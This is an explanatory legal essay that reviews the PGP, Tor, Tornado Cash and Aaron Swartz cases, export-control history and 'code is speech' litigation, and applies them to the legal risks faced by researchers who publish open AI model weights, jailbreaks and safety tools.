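# What the PGP, Tor, Tornado Cash and Aaron Swartz cases mean for researchers who release AI models and security tools

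## The cases and the ways a software author can become liable

Dual-use software has both lawful and harmful uses. Encryption hides a dissident's letters and a fraudster's accounts equally well, and a program that finds security holes helps people fix them or break in through them. Since the early 1990s, governments, especially the US government, have investigated, prosecuted and sanctioned people who write or run such programs. Many of the same laws can apply to researchers who release artificial intelligence (AI) models or tools for testing them, so it is natural to look to the older software cases for guidance.

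Those researchers release open weights, jailbreaks and safety tools. Open weights are the trained numerical parameters of an AI model, published so that anyone can download and run the model. A jailbreak is a way to get an AI model to give responses that its safeguards are meant to block, and it can be as simple as a cleverly worded request. A safety tool is software or data for testing, monitoring or understanding AI models. Some safety tools contain harmful material, because testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests requires a list of them.

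### Four cases

In the 1990s, programmers known as the cypherpunks promoted privacy through encryption and argued about it on a mailing list. They closely followed the case of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Federal prosecutors in California spent three years investigating whether the program's appearance on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, had broken the law on exporting encryption. They closed the case in January 1996.

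Tor is free software that hides the origin of a user's internet traffic from websites by passing it through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. Its developers faced no prosecution for writing it, but police in several countries pursued relay operators. Russia arrested Dmitry Bogatov in 2017 and later cleared him, and an Austrian court convicted William Weber in 2014.

Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools users' deposits and lets them withdraw to new addresses so that outsiders cannot trace the money. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. A Dutch court convicted one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, on one of three counts in 2025.

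Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for open access to information, downloaded about 4.8 million articles from the journal archive JSTOR through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud and computer crimes, and he died by suicide in January 2013, three months before his trial was due to begin.

In three of the four cases, nobody was punished for writing code, though all four are often retold that way. In the Tornado Cash case, that question is in dispute. Zimmermann was never charged. His lawyer, Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, sent the cypherpunks the text of the prosecutors' letter and a press statement in which they declined to prosecute "any individuals" over the posting of PGP. The charges against Swartz concerned how he obtained documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Hacker Charged With Stealing Over Four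 Million Documents From MIT Network* (2011) lists them as wire fraud, computer fraud, illegally taking information from a protected computer and damaging one through recklessness. Prosecutors also alleged that he meant to put the articles on file-sharing sites, but nobody accused him of releasing a harmful tool.

| Case | Act | Law invoked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP: Zimmermann | Wrote an encryption program that reached Usenet in 1991 | US export controls on encryption | Investigation closed in 1996; no charges |
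| Tor: developers | Wrote and published anonymity software | No criminal law | No prosecution |
| Tor: relay operators | Ran relays; Weber also made offers to a correspondent in chat messages | Austrian law on aiding a crime (Weber); Russian charge of inciting terrorism (Bogatov) | Weber: three months' jail with a three-year probation period. Bogatov: cleared |
| Tornado Cash: Storm | Co-founded, funded and promoted a mixer | US conspiracy charges: unlicensed money transmission, money laundering, sanctions violations | Convicted on the first in 2025; jury deadlocked on the other two |
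| Tornado Cash: Pertsev | Helped develop the mixer | Dutch money-laundering law | Sentenced in 2024 to five years and four months; appealed |
| Tornado Cash: the software | Processed stolen funds among others | US sanctions | Blacklisted in 2022; appeal court ruled against the Treasury in 2024; sanctions lifted in 2025 |
| Swartz | Downloaded articles through MIT's network | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; wire fraud | Died in 2013 before trial |

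### From investigation to precedent

The outcomes in the last column differ in legal weight as well as severity. In American law, a precedent is a court's ruling on a point of law that later courts have to follow, and most of what happens to a defendant does not set one.

An investigation is the clearest example, because no judge ever tests the government's theory. Prosecutors gave no reasons when they dropped the PGP case. In *Re*, a reply on the cypherpunks' list, McCullagh (1996) relayed the prosecutor William Keane's warning to the Wall Street Journal that the decision "shouldn't be interpreted as meaning anything." Dubois gave the list a similar warning, writing that exporting encryption software was still illegal and that people who did it would probably face prosecution. He could only guess why the government had dropped the case. Perhaps Zimmermann had broken no law, or perhaps the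 government feared that a judge would find that posting a program on an American site was not an "export", or would strike down the export law as unconstitutional. Because the case never reached a judge, it did not settle whether such posting was an export or whether the law was constitutional.

The next step is an indictment, a formal accusation by a grand jury, which is a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence and decide whether it justifies a trial. An indictment does not establish guilt, and prosecutors can replace it with a longer one. Swartz's first indictment, in July 2011, had four counts, and the second, in September 2012, had thirteen. The maximum sentences that prosecutors announce at this stage are a poor forecast of the actual punishment. The Department of Justice put Swartz's maximum at 35 years. Yet according to MIT News' *FAQ on report to President Reif regarding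 MIT and Aaron Swartz*, some of the plea deals that prosecutors discussed could have capped the required jail time at three to six months, and one would have let him argue for none, though no offer guaranteed he would avoid jail.

Defendants who plead guilty usually do so in return for a lighter charge or sentence. The plea needs a judge's approval, but because neither side contests whether the law covers the conduct, the result doesn't bind later courts. A prosecutor may still cite a series of earlier pleas when negotiating with another defendant, who can answer that no court has ruled on that question.

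Even a verdict after a full trial is not a precedent. Jurors apply the law as the judge explains it and give no reasons. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) reports from the verdict form that Storm's jury could not agree on Count 1, conspiracy to commit money laundering, or Count 3, conspiracy to violate the sanctions law. A deadlock is neither a conviction nor an acquittal, and prosecutors may retry those counts. The trial judge's written rulings can persuade other judges but do not bind them. Verdicts still change behaviour. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises people who develop or operate mixers to ask a lawyer whether they are running a money transmitting business and, if so, how to get a licence.

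Binding rulings come from appeals, in which a higher court reviews whether the trial court got the law right. A federal appeal court's published opinions bind the trial courts in its region, and only the Supreme Court's bind all of them. An opinion binds only on the points it decides. For example, the federal appeal court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the government had tied his conduct closely enough to the District of Columbia to try him there and had reliable forensic evidence linking him to the service. Those findings matter to other people accused of running a mixer, but they do not settle what a person risks by publishing a mixer's code.

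Sanctions and civil suits are separate processes. The Treasury, part of the executive branch, imposes a sanction by adding a name to a list, and Americans may then no longer deal with the person or thing named. No trial is needed first, and the listing sets no precedent, although a court challenge to it can. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable code. That ruling is the only entry in the table that any American court has to follow, and it binds only courts in those three states.

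In a civil suit, someone who claims to have suffered harm asks for money or a court order. The claimant needs less proof than a prosecutor does, and nobody goes to prison. *Legal Attacks Against Tor* (Schneier, 2014) notes that a revenge-porn suit in Texas named Tor as a defendant on the ground that it gave privacy to the operators of pornographic websites. In civil suits too, only a ruling on appeal would bind other courts.

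Austria and the Netherlands have civil-law systems, in which earlier judgments guide later courts but generally do not formally bind them. Weber's conviction carries even less weight because it came from a regional court and no higher court examined its reasoning. He told reporters that he would not appeal because of the legal fees.

The early stages of a case can still harm a software author. Zimmermann was never charged, but he needed a defence fund and a team of lawyers who worked mostly without pay. Storm had raised more than $2.5 million in donations for his defence by the time his trial opened.

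### The mental element

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove both what the defendant did and what the defendant knew or intended, which is called the mental element, or *mens rea*. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), U.S. Supreme Court justices ranked four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The ranking follows the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that American legal scholars produced in 1962. Federal statutes often use a fifth term, "willfully", which fits the ranking less neatly.

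Suppose a programmer publishes a program that guesses passwords, meant for people who have locked themselves out of their own files.

- Negligence is failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. The programmer leaves a real company's login page in the sample settings without a thought, and beginners who run the program unchanged bombard that company with guesses.
- Recklessness is seeing a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. The programmer spots the address the night before release and cannot be bothered to remove it.
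- Knowledge is awareness that a result is practically certain, whether or not one wants it. A user writes that he will run the program against his former employer's accounts that evening if somebody fixes a bug. The programmer believes him, does not care either way, and sends the fix.
- Purpose is a conscious desire for the result. The programmer sends the same fix because the user has promised him a share of whatever he steals.
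- Wilfulness often means awareness that one's conduct is unlawful. A lawyer tells the programmer that he needs a government licence to send the program to a certain foreign customer, and he sends it without one.

Wilfulness does not fit neatly at the top of the ladder because its example concerns what the programmer knows about the law, while the other four concern what he knows about the world or wants to happen in it. The word's meaning also varies between statutes, and *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021) cites an appeal court that called it "a chameleon". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), federal criminal statutes have no uniform standards for mental states and no generally applicable definitions of the terms. A lawyer therefore has to look up how courts have read the particular offence and which parts of it the mental-state term applies to.

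Software authors have some protection because negligence is rarely enough for a federal crime. Where a statute does not mention a mental state, Foster explains, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require one, typically knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. The main exception is a limited class of strict-liability offences, which do not depend on the defendant's state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's examples involve explosives and toxic substances.

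Good motives help a defendant much less than people expect, because motive is separate from the mental element of an offence. Foster quotes a 2021 appeal ruling that a defendant with the best of motives can still be guilty. A researcher who breaks into a system to expose a danger may still have the mental state that the statute describes. The motive may affect whether prosecutors bring the case and what sentence the court imposes.

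Other countries classify criminal states of mind differently. Austrian law recognises indirect intent, in which a person seriously considers a result possible and accepts it. This requires less than the practical certainty that American law calls knowledge, and in Austria it is normally enough for aiding a crime. Husovec (2014), in *Austrian Court Sentenced a Tor Exit Node Operator*, nevertheless thought that merely providing a relay would not meet even this lower standard. The evidence that counted against Weber was a set of chat messages, including one in which he told an unidentified correspondent, "You can host child porn on our servers".

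### Four acts

Weber's messages show why it matters exactly what a defendant did. Publishing a tool, operating a service, accessing someone else's system and helping a particular user fall under different laws, and each leaves different evidence of what the person knew.

Someone who publishes a tool gives it to everyone at once and then loses control of it. The publisher may be sure that some users will do harm without knowing of any particular user who will. Releasing open weights or posting a jailbreak in a paper is publication of this kind. PGP is the closest example, though it was unclear whether Zimmermann himself had published it online. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that he maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet.

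An operator keeps making decisions after launch, so what the operator learns later can count toward liability. The government built its case against Storm on this. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (2025), prosecutors said that he and his partners had paid for critical infrastructure and cashed out more than $12 million, and that he kept transmitting money from one large theft after the FBI had publicly attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. A company or laboratory that runs a model on its own servers for outside users is also an operator, and it can learn things from complaints and usage logs that a publisher of weights would never learn.

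Access cases, such as Swartz's, depend on whether the person had permission, and someone can break the law on access without writing or releasing anything. For AI researchers, the question of permission comes up when they test a model that runs on another company's computers, especially if the company's terms forbid the test.

A conversation can be enough to count as helping a particular user. Schneier's post at first linked to a report that treated the Austrian case as one about Tor. He added a correction a day later, after readers pointed out that Weber's sentence rested on his offer to host the material and his advice to use Tor for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, said in its *Legal FAQ* for relay operators that it knew of no individual "sued, prosecuted, or convicted for running a Tor relay". EFF last reviewed that guidance in March 2023,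 nearly nine years after the Graz judgment, so the statement is defensible only if Weber's crime was what he offered a correspondent and not running the relay. A jailbreak researcher who publishes a method and then coaches a stranger through using it for a fraud has likewise moved from the first act, publishing, to the fourth, helping a particular user.

The line between publishing and operating is the hardest to draw because one project can involve both. Tornado Cash ran partly on programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, not even its founders, could change or switch off. It also had a website, and people promoted the project and paid its running costs.

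## PGP and the treatment of publication as export

Zimmermann wrote PGP and released it for free in 1991. He ran no service for its users, so any charge against him would have had to treat the release itself as a crime.

PGP encrypts email and files. Two people who want to exchange secret messages normally have to agree on a key first, which is awkward if they have never met and someone may be listening. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key and keeps a linked key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key decrypts it. Public-key encryption is slow, so PGP encrypted only a short key this way. *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) lists the components of version 2.6.2. That version compressed the message and encrypted it with a fast conventional cipher, IDEA, under a new random key. It then encrypted that key with the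 recipient's public key, using the RSA algorithm. RSA also let senders sign messages, so that recipients could check who had written them.

Zimmermann hurried to finish the first version of PGP and missed five mortgage payments while he worked on it. A Senate crime bill contained a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read users' messages, and he wanted people to have PGP before a ban could follow.

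### Why encryption counted as a weapon

The Arms Export Control Act, in the US Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* (2012), lets the President draw up the US Munitions List of "defense articles", which nobody may export without a licence. The State Department ran the system through its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Governments had long been the main users of cryptography, for military and diplomatic messages. The United States also had a reason to limit the spread of good encryption, because its National Security Agency (NSA) eavesdrops on foreign communications. In 2004 a retired NSA official, Robert Morris Sr., told Zimmermann that the agency had worried particularly about PGP's source code, its human-readable program text, because it would teach others to write similar software.

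The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1992) listed encryption under "Auxiliary Military Equipment". The entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", with exceptions for cash machines, message authentication and a few other narrow uses, none of which applied to PGP. PGP's civilian purpose did not exempt it either, because the regulations made the intended use after export irrelevant.

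The argument that a free program on Usenet was an unlicensed arms export had four steps:

1. PGP could keep messages secret, so it was a defence article.
2. Sending a defence article out of the country "in any manner" was an export, whether or not anyone paid for it.
3. Usenet servers automatically passed new posts to one another, and within hours copies of PGP had reached machines abroad.
4. Nobody had obtained a licence.

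The third step, treating posting as export, was the doubtful one, and no court had ruled on it. Posting a file to an American server puts it within foreigners' reach, but arguably the operators of other servers, or the foreigners themselves, take it out of the country. In Reason's *Code Blues*, Danny Weitzner, then a lawyer at EFF, described posting encryption software as "tantamount to exporting it" under the government's interpretation at the time.

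ITAR exempted information in the "public domain", meaning published material that the public could get from bookstores, newsstands, libraries or open subscriptions. In October 1994 the US State Department (1994) told an engineer, Philip Karn, that the exemption applied only to "technical data", such as blueprints and instructions, and that cryptographic software was not technical data. Under this interpretation, cryptographic software was not exempt even if anyone could download it.

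A defence lawyer could have disputed that, because the 1992 definition of technical data expressly included "computer software". But the argument was risky, because disclosing technical data to a foreigner was an export even inside the United States. If a court accepted that PGP was technical data but rejected the public-domain claim, prosecutors would no longer have needed to show that Zimmermann had sent anything across a border. They might still have had to disprove the public-domain claim. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), a case about technical documents, the Ninth Circuit approved jury instructions that put this burden on the government.

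### What prosecutors had to prove

An illegal export is a crime only if the defendant acts "willfully". The maximum sentence in 1991 was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to the amendment history on CustomsMobile, and Congress raised the maximum prison term to 20 years in 2010. Newspapers reported lower figures, such as the 51 months Arthur gave in the Independent, which was probably the top of the sentencing-guideline range for a first offender.

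Prosecutors also had to connect Zimmermann to the export, and he had not posted the program himself. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he recalled sending it to two friends, Allan Hoeltje, who put it on Peacenet, a network for political activists, and Kelly Goen, who uploaded it to Usenet and to bulletin boards around the country. To convict Zimmermann, prosecutors would have needed to show that giving his friends the files was itself an export, or that he had wilfully caused or helped them to export the files, which is a form of aiding and abetting that ITAR also prohibited.

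The law on wilfulness favoured Zimmermann. The prosecutors worked in San Jose, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and that circuit's appeal court had already interpreted the wilfulness requirement in an earlier version of the statute. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Lizarraga* (1976), border officers had found ammunition hidden in the defendant's truck. He admitted that he meant to take it to Mexico but said he did not know this was illegal. The court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that such knowledge did not matter. It held that prosecutors had to prove he "voluntarily and intentionally violated a known legal duty". The judges reasoned that the Munitions List was long and contained things that people might export innocently, such as "privacy devices".

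It is less clear what Zimmermann knew in 1991. Goen marked the Usenet post "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann later wrote that he had thought the tag controlled where the post went, when it was only advisory. A jury that believed him could have taken the tag as evidence that he had tried to keep PGP in the country, but a prosecutor could have used it to argue that he knew of a duty not to export it. The Peacenet copy was harder to explain, because activists all over the world could reach that network.

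In The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, said that his client had never intentionally exported PGP but had wanted people "to have it and pass it around." Twenty-five years later, in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, and had kept quiet about this during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. That admission would have supported a claim that he meant his friends to export the program, but it would not have proved that he knew the law forbade it.

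Later versions of PGP raised another possible charge. Zimmermann recruited volunteers abroad, and they released PGP 2.0 in about ten foreign languages in September 1992. Under ITAR, helping foreigners develop a defence article was a "defense service" that required approval, even if all the information was in the public domain. Nothing in the published record shows that prosecutors considered this charge, but an American who ran an international free-software project that used encryption could have faced it.

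### The investigation

Customs agents from San Jose contacted Zimmermann in February 1993. According to *Cyber Rebel* (Harrington, 1996), Zimmermann at first thought they wanted his help. His lawyer, Dubois, normally kept clients away from investigators but let Zimmermann talk to them because he thought his client was plainly not a criminal.

By September a federal grand jury was gathering evidence. William Keane, an assistant US attorney, ran the case under Michael Yamaguchi, the US attorney for Northern California, and Special Agent Robin Sterzer led the Customs side. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, a message to the cypherpunks' list, Zimmermann (1993) called himself the principal target. Keane's office had ordered ViaCrypt, an Arizona company about to sell a licensed version of PGP, to hand over all records of "international distribution" involving PGP or Zimmermann since 1 June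 1991. Customs told Zimmermann that the case had escalated because the State Department had recently ruled that PGP was not exportable. The ruling came two years after the Usenet post, so it could not show what he had known at the time.

A second subpoena went to Austin Code Works, a Texas software publisher, for records on Moby Crypto, a collection of encryption source code. Ward, who compiled the collection, wrote in *Subpoena served on Crypto* (1993) that an NSA employee had already telephoned the company with concerns about exporting it. He had deliberately left out any program a computer could run directly, and he argued that the same code was in books and journals that Americans exported freely.

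Zimmermann kept travelling and giving talks. When he came home through Dulles Airport in November 1994, Customs officers searched his bags twice and questioned him without his lawyer. Dubois estimated that the defence would have cost low to middle six figures if everyone had charged for their work. The defence fund had reached only the middle five figures. Another lawyer, Joe Burton, worked unpaid for a second person under investigation, whom the defence team never named.

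On 11 January 1996 Keane told Dubois that the government would not prosecute. IEEE reported that he had decided this in consultation with the Justice Department and other administration officials. The US attorney said in a statement that there would be no further comment on the reasons.

Others have offered explanations for the decision not to charge Zimmermann. In the Associated Press' *AP story on PGP* (1996), Garfinkel suggested that prosecutors wanted to avoid "the public relations nightmare" of trying him while keeping everyone else scared. Dubois mentioned the legal risks to the government, and also that officials may not have wanted a public argument over whether citizens had a right to communicate in complete privacy. Timing may also have forced a decision, because the usual five-year limit for bringing federal charges would have run out in June 1996 for the Usenet post.

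The difficulty of proving the case is enough to explain the outcome. Zimmermann had not posted the program, he had asked for a "US only" label, and the local appeal court required proof that a defendant knew the law. But no public document shows that these were the reasons. Policy may have played some part. Keane consulted administration officials, and the government had been reviewing its encryption controls since 1993.

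### The source code in print

While he was under investigation, Zimmermann published PGP's entire source code as a book, *PGP Source Code and Internals* (MIT Press, 1995). In the preface, he openly explained that a reader could scan the pages, convert them to text with recognition software, and compile the result into a working copy of PGP. He wrote that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library.

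Zimmermann had reason to expect this to work. In March 1994 the State Department had decided that it had no jurisdiction over *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed at the back. It then refused to exempt a disk of the same code that Karn had submitted. EFF's file on the dispute quotes the department's reason, which was that each listing on the disk was in a separate file that a computer could easily compile. Foreign users had to spend a few days scanning and correcting the code in Zimmermann's book, but the department had already allowed encryption code out of the country in printed form.

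In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of printed source code for PGP 5.0 and released a version of the program that no one had exported electronically. This would be hard to repeat with AI models, because even a fairly small model with seven billion parameters would fill 1.4 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

### From the Munitions List to an email notice

The rules loosened slowly after January 1996. In February, the US State Department (1996) relaxed the licence requirement for people who temporarily took encryption products abroad for their own use. On 30 December, the US State Department (1996) removed civilian encryption from the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department began regulating it under its Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods.

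The law no longer treated encryption as a weapon, but publishing it online became riskier in one respect. Commerce's new rules controlled encryption source code in electronic form but not in print. They also settled a question the Zimmermann case had left open, by counting it as an export to make encryption software available on an internet site unless the publisher took adequate precautions against transfers abroad.

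In January 2000, a new licence exception allowed anyone to post publicly available encryption source code without prior review, as long as they sent the government the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. Knowingly exporting code to embargoed countries remained illegal, but posting it where anyone could download it did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it there. An amendment in October 2000 extended the exception to object code compiled from such source code.

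Today section 742.15(b) of the Export Administration Regulations puts publicly available encryption source code outside the regulations, subject only to a notice requirement. That requirement covered all such code until March 2021, but now covers only code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which means proprietary or unpublished cryptographic methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

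| What someone publishes | Notice required now |
|---|---|
| Source code that uses standard, published encryption | None |
| Source code that uses non-standard cryptography | Email to the Commerce Department and the NSA's encryption coordinator, with the web address or a copy |
| Free object code whose source code is also public and qualifies | None beyond any notice due for the source code |
| Object code alone | This provision does not apply; other rules may |

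Someone who sends notice of non-standard encryption code has to update the notice if the code's web address changes. Someone who sends copies of the code has to send new ones whenever they change the encryption functions. Including an ordinary encryption library in a tool does not require a researcher to email the government, though many older guides say it does.

### Why the government gave way

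Zimmermann has suggested that the investigation helped to end the controls by making PGP famous and starting a public controversy. He is not a neutral witness, but others at the time also thought the case had helped to spread the program. Failed enforcement is still a weak explanation for the change in the rules. Eleven months after Keane closed the case, the government wrote into the regulations that posting encryption online was an export. It did not adopt the liberal rule for public source code for another three years.

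Commercial pressure fits the timing better. In January 1996, CDT's *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996) reported that exporters could not sell encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computer time to break a message protected by one. It took him eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the same search on IDEA's 128-bit keys would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. American companies could not compete abroad with products that a hobbyist could break. They had fought the limit since at least 1994, when an attempt in Congress to relax it failed. The administration cited market demand when it announced the 2000 rules.

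The availability of strong encryption abroad strengthened the companies' argument that the controls were costing them sales without keeping the technology from anyone. In 1993 Ward could already list servers in Milan, Oxford and Finland that carried PGP's source code. The controls survived for years after that, so foreign copies cannot have been decisive on their own.

The lawsuits probably explain the special treatment of source code. Software companies mostly sold object code and had little to gain from a rule for programs that people gave away, while the plaintiffs who challenged the controls, Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, wanted to publish source code. Litigation does not explain the 1996 transfer to Commerce. A trial judge ruled for Bernstein three weeks before the transfer, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department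 of State* (1996), but President Clinton had already signed the order for it in November. The timing in 1999 is more suggestive, because an appeal panel sided with Bernstein in May and the White House announced the new policy in September. Trade can account for most of the liberalisation, but the exception for free source code looks like an attempt to remove the grievance of the strongest plaintiffs.

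### Publishing without a ruling

A researcher can reasonably infer from the end of the PGP case that it is hard to convict someone for publication alone when the law requires wilfulness and someone else uploaded the files. It does not follow that publication was legal, as the regulations of December 1996 soon showed.

People who publish encryption code today rely on a regulation that covers only encryption code and that the Commerce Department can amend. When control of encryption exports moved from the State Department to Commerce in 1996, the State Department treated its part of the change as a foreign-affairs matter, skipped the usual public comment procedure and put the change into effect the day it was published. When EFF cited the 1990s in criticizing the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, it relied on what courts had said about code as speech, not on Zimmermann's case.

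The investigation also shows that much can depend on what an author wrote and asked for at the time of release. A note saying "this should reach people in every country" could help a prosecutor, and so could an official letter saying the item needs a licence. When Karn asked the State Department about his disk, it told him clearly that he needed a licence to export it, so he could hardly have claimed afterwards that he didn't know. Zimmermann had no such letter in 1991. But deliberately avoiding official answers is a poor defence. Arent Fox's *ITAR Criminal Violations* describes a Tenth Circuit case in which the defendant had refused to read a document about an export ban, and the court let the jury treat his deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

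## When computer code is protected as speech

Because prosecutors dropped the PGP case, no judge decided whether the government could have stopped Zimmermann from publishing his program. Other programmers took that question to court, relying on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech. Their lawsuits gave rise to the slogan "code is speech".

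The slogan "code is speech" combines two questions that judges treat separately. They first ask whether the First Amendment covers the material. If it does, they ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it, so a publisher can win on the first question and still lose the case.

### Coverage and scrutiny

Conduct without words can count as speech, but only if the person means to express something. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, contrast burning a flag in protest, which the First Amendment protects, with dropping one into a fire by accident, which it does not.

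How strictly a court reviews a restriction, which lawyers call the level of scrutiny, depends mainly on what the restriction targets.

| Level of review | When it usually applies | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The First Amendment does not cover the material | A legitimate aim and a rational link between the law and that aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law targets what covered material does, and any effect on expression is incidental | An important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and no more restriction of speech than that aim requires |
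| Strict scrutiny | The law targets the message | A compelling aim and the least restrictive way of achieving it |

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny but often win under intermediate scrutiny. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* quotes the Supreme Court as saying that a regulation can pass the intermediate test without being the least restrictive option.

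The government faces extra obstacles when it imposes a prior restraint, which stops publication in advance. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, which directly ban publishing something, from "administrative" ones, which are licensing schemes. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more willing to accept licensing, but since a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship they have expected officials to decide quickly and prompt judicial review to be available if a license is refused.

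A rule that requires a licence before anyone posts encryption code could fall under several of these headings. In the 1990s, some judges saw the code as a scientist's way of explaining an idea, which makes the rule look like censorship. Others saw it as a device for scrambling messages, which makes the rule look like product regulation.

### The encryption lawsuits

The first ruling came in the case of Philip Karn, who argued that the State Department had violated the First Amendment by requiring a licence to export his disk of encryption code when the same code could leave the country freely in a book. In March 1996 Charles Richey, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled against him. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech, but he upheld the control under intermediate scrutiny. He chose that standard because he reasoned that the government was worried about foreigners'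 use of encryption rather than any idea in the code. An appeal court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of encryption exports, and it never ruled on the constitutional question. Richey's decision binds no other court, but it shows that treating code as speech may give it little protection if a judge accepts the government's account of its own purpose.

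Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, did better in court. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused to let Bernstein publish either the source code or an academic paper describing the algorithm. The trial judge ruled that both were speech, and suggested that even object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, was a protected language.

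In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with Bernstein on narrower grounds. It ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on encryption source code, because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection against delay. The government had argued that the rules targeted a function, since anyone could turn the source code into a working program. The majority answered that cryptographers also wrote source code for each other to read. The appeal judge Krause (2026) later stressed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the majority relied on evidence that cryptographers did use source code to state hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about how people used it to express ideas. The dissenting judge thought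 that source code was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The dispute ended before the rehearing took place. Lawyers still quote the 1999 opinion for its reasoning, but it has no legal force, even in California.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They didn't require evidence that anyone had used Junger's code to exchange ideas. They left the code's capabilities to be considered at the second stage, when deciding whether the government could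 restrict it, and told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

*Junger* is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and is the best precedent for someone who publishes source code. But the government had relaxed the export rules three months before the ruling, and the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the old or the new version was valid.

### How Corley won on coverage and lost

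Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted the source and object code of a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under a federal ban on distributing tools for bypassing copyright protection. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld an order that prohibited him from posting the program.

The court distinguished code by its audience. As Krause reads the decision, instructions from a programmer to a computer are never speech. A program's communication with an ordinary user may or may not be speech, and it doesn't become speech just because the user must click something to run the program. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech if it conveys information a human can understand. The court included object code in this last group because some programmers can read it, though with difficulty.

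The First Amendment therefore covered Corley's program, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. It reasoned that the law applied to the program because of its capacity to make a computer decrypt DVDs, and that this capacity was not speech. The government could therefore restrict the program's distribution, even though programmers could also read the code and learn from it.

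This is a bigger obstacle for AI developers than the encryption cases suggest. A legislature that wanted to restrict a model because it helps people make weapons could say, as the government did in Corley's case, that it was concerned with what the file did. The developer might then lose even after establishing that the file was also speech.

### Printable guns and the five factors

The next appeals came from Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In May 2013, days after the company released the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, the State Department ordered it to take them down under the arms-export rules that had once covered PGP. The company sued in 2015.

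In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let the company post the files while the lawsuit continued, without deciding the speech question. According to von Sohsten (2026), in *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the majority reasoned that wrongly blocking the files would lose the company some time, while files wrongly released could never be recalled. A dissenting judge objected that the government was restraining lawful, unclassified publication merely by invoking national security, under a licensing scheme with almost no judicial review. The government settled in 2018, and a State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds.

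A court could use the majority's reasoning against open weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group that defends open models, told the Commerce Department that nobody can withdraw a model once it is on the open web. An AI developer might therefore lose the early, temporary stage of a lawsuit, and that stage could last for years before any judge decided whether weights were speech.

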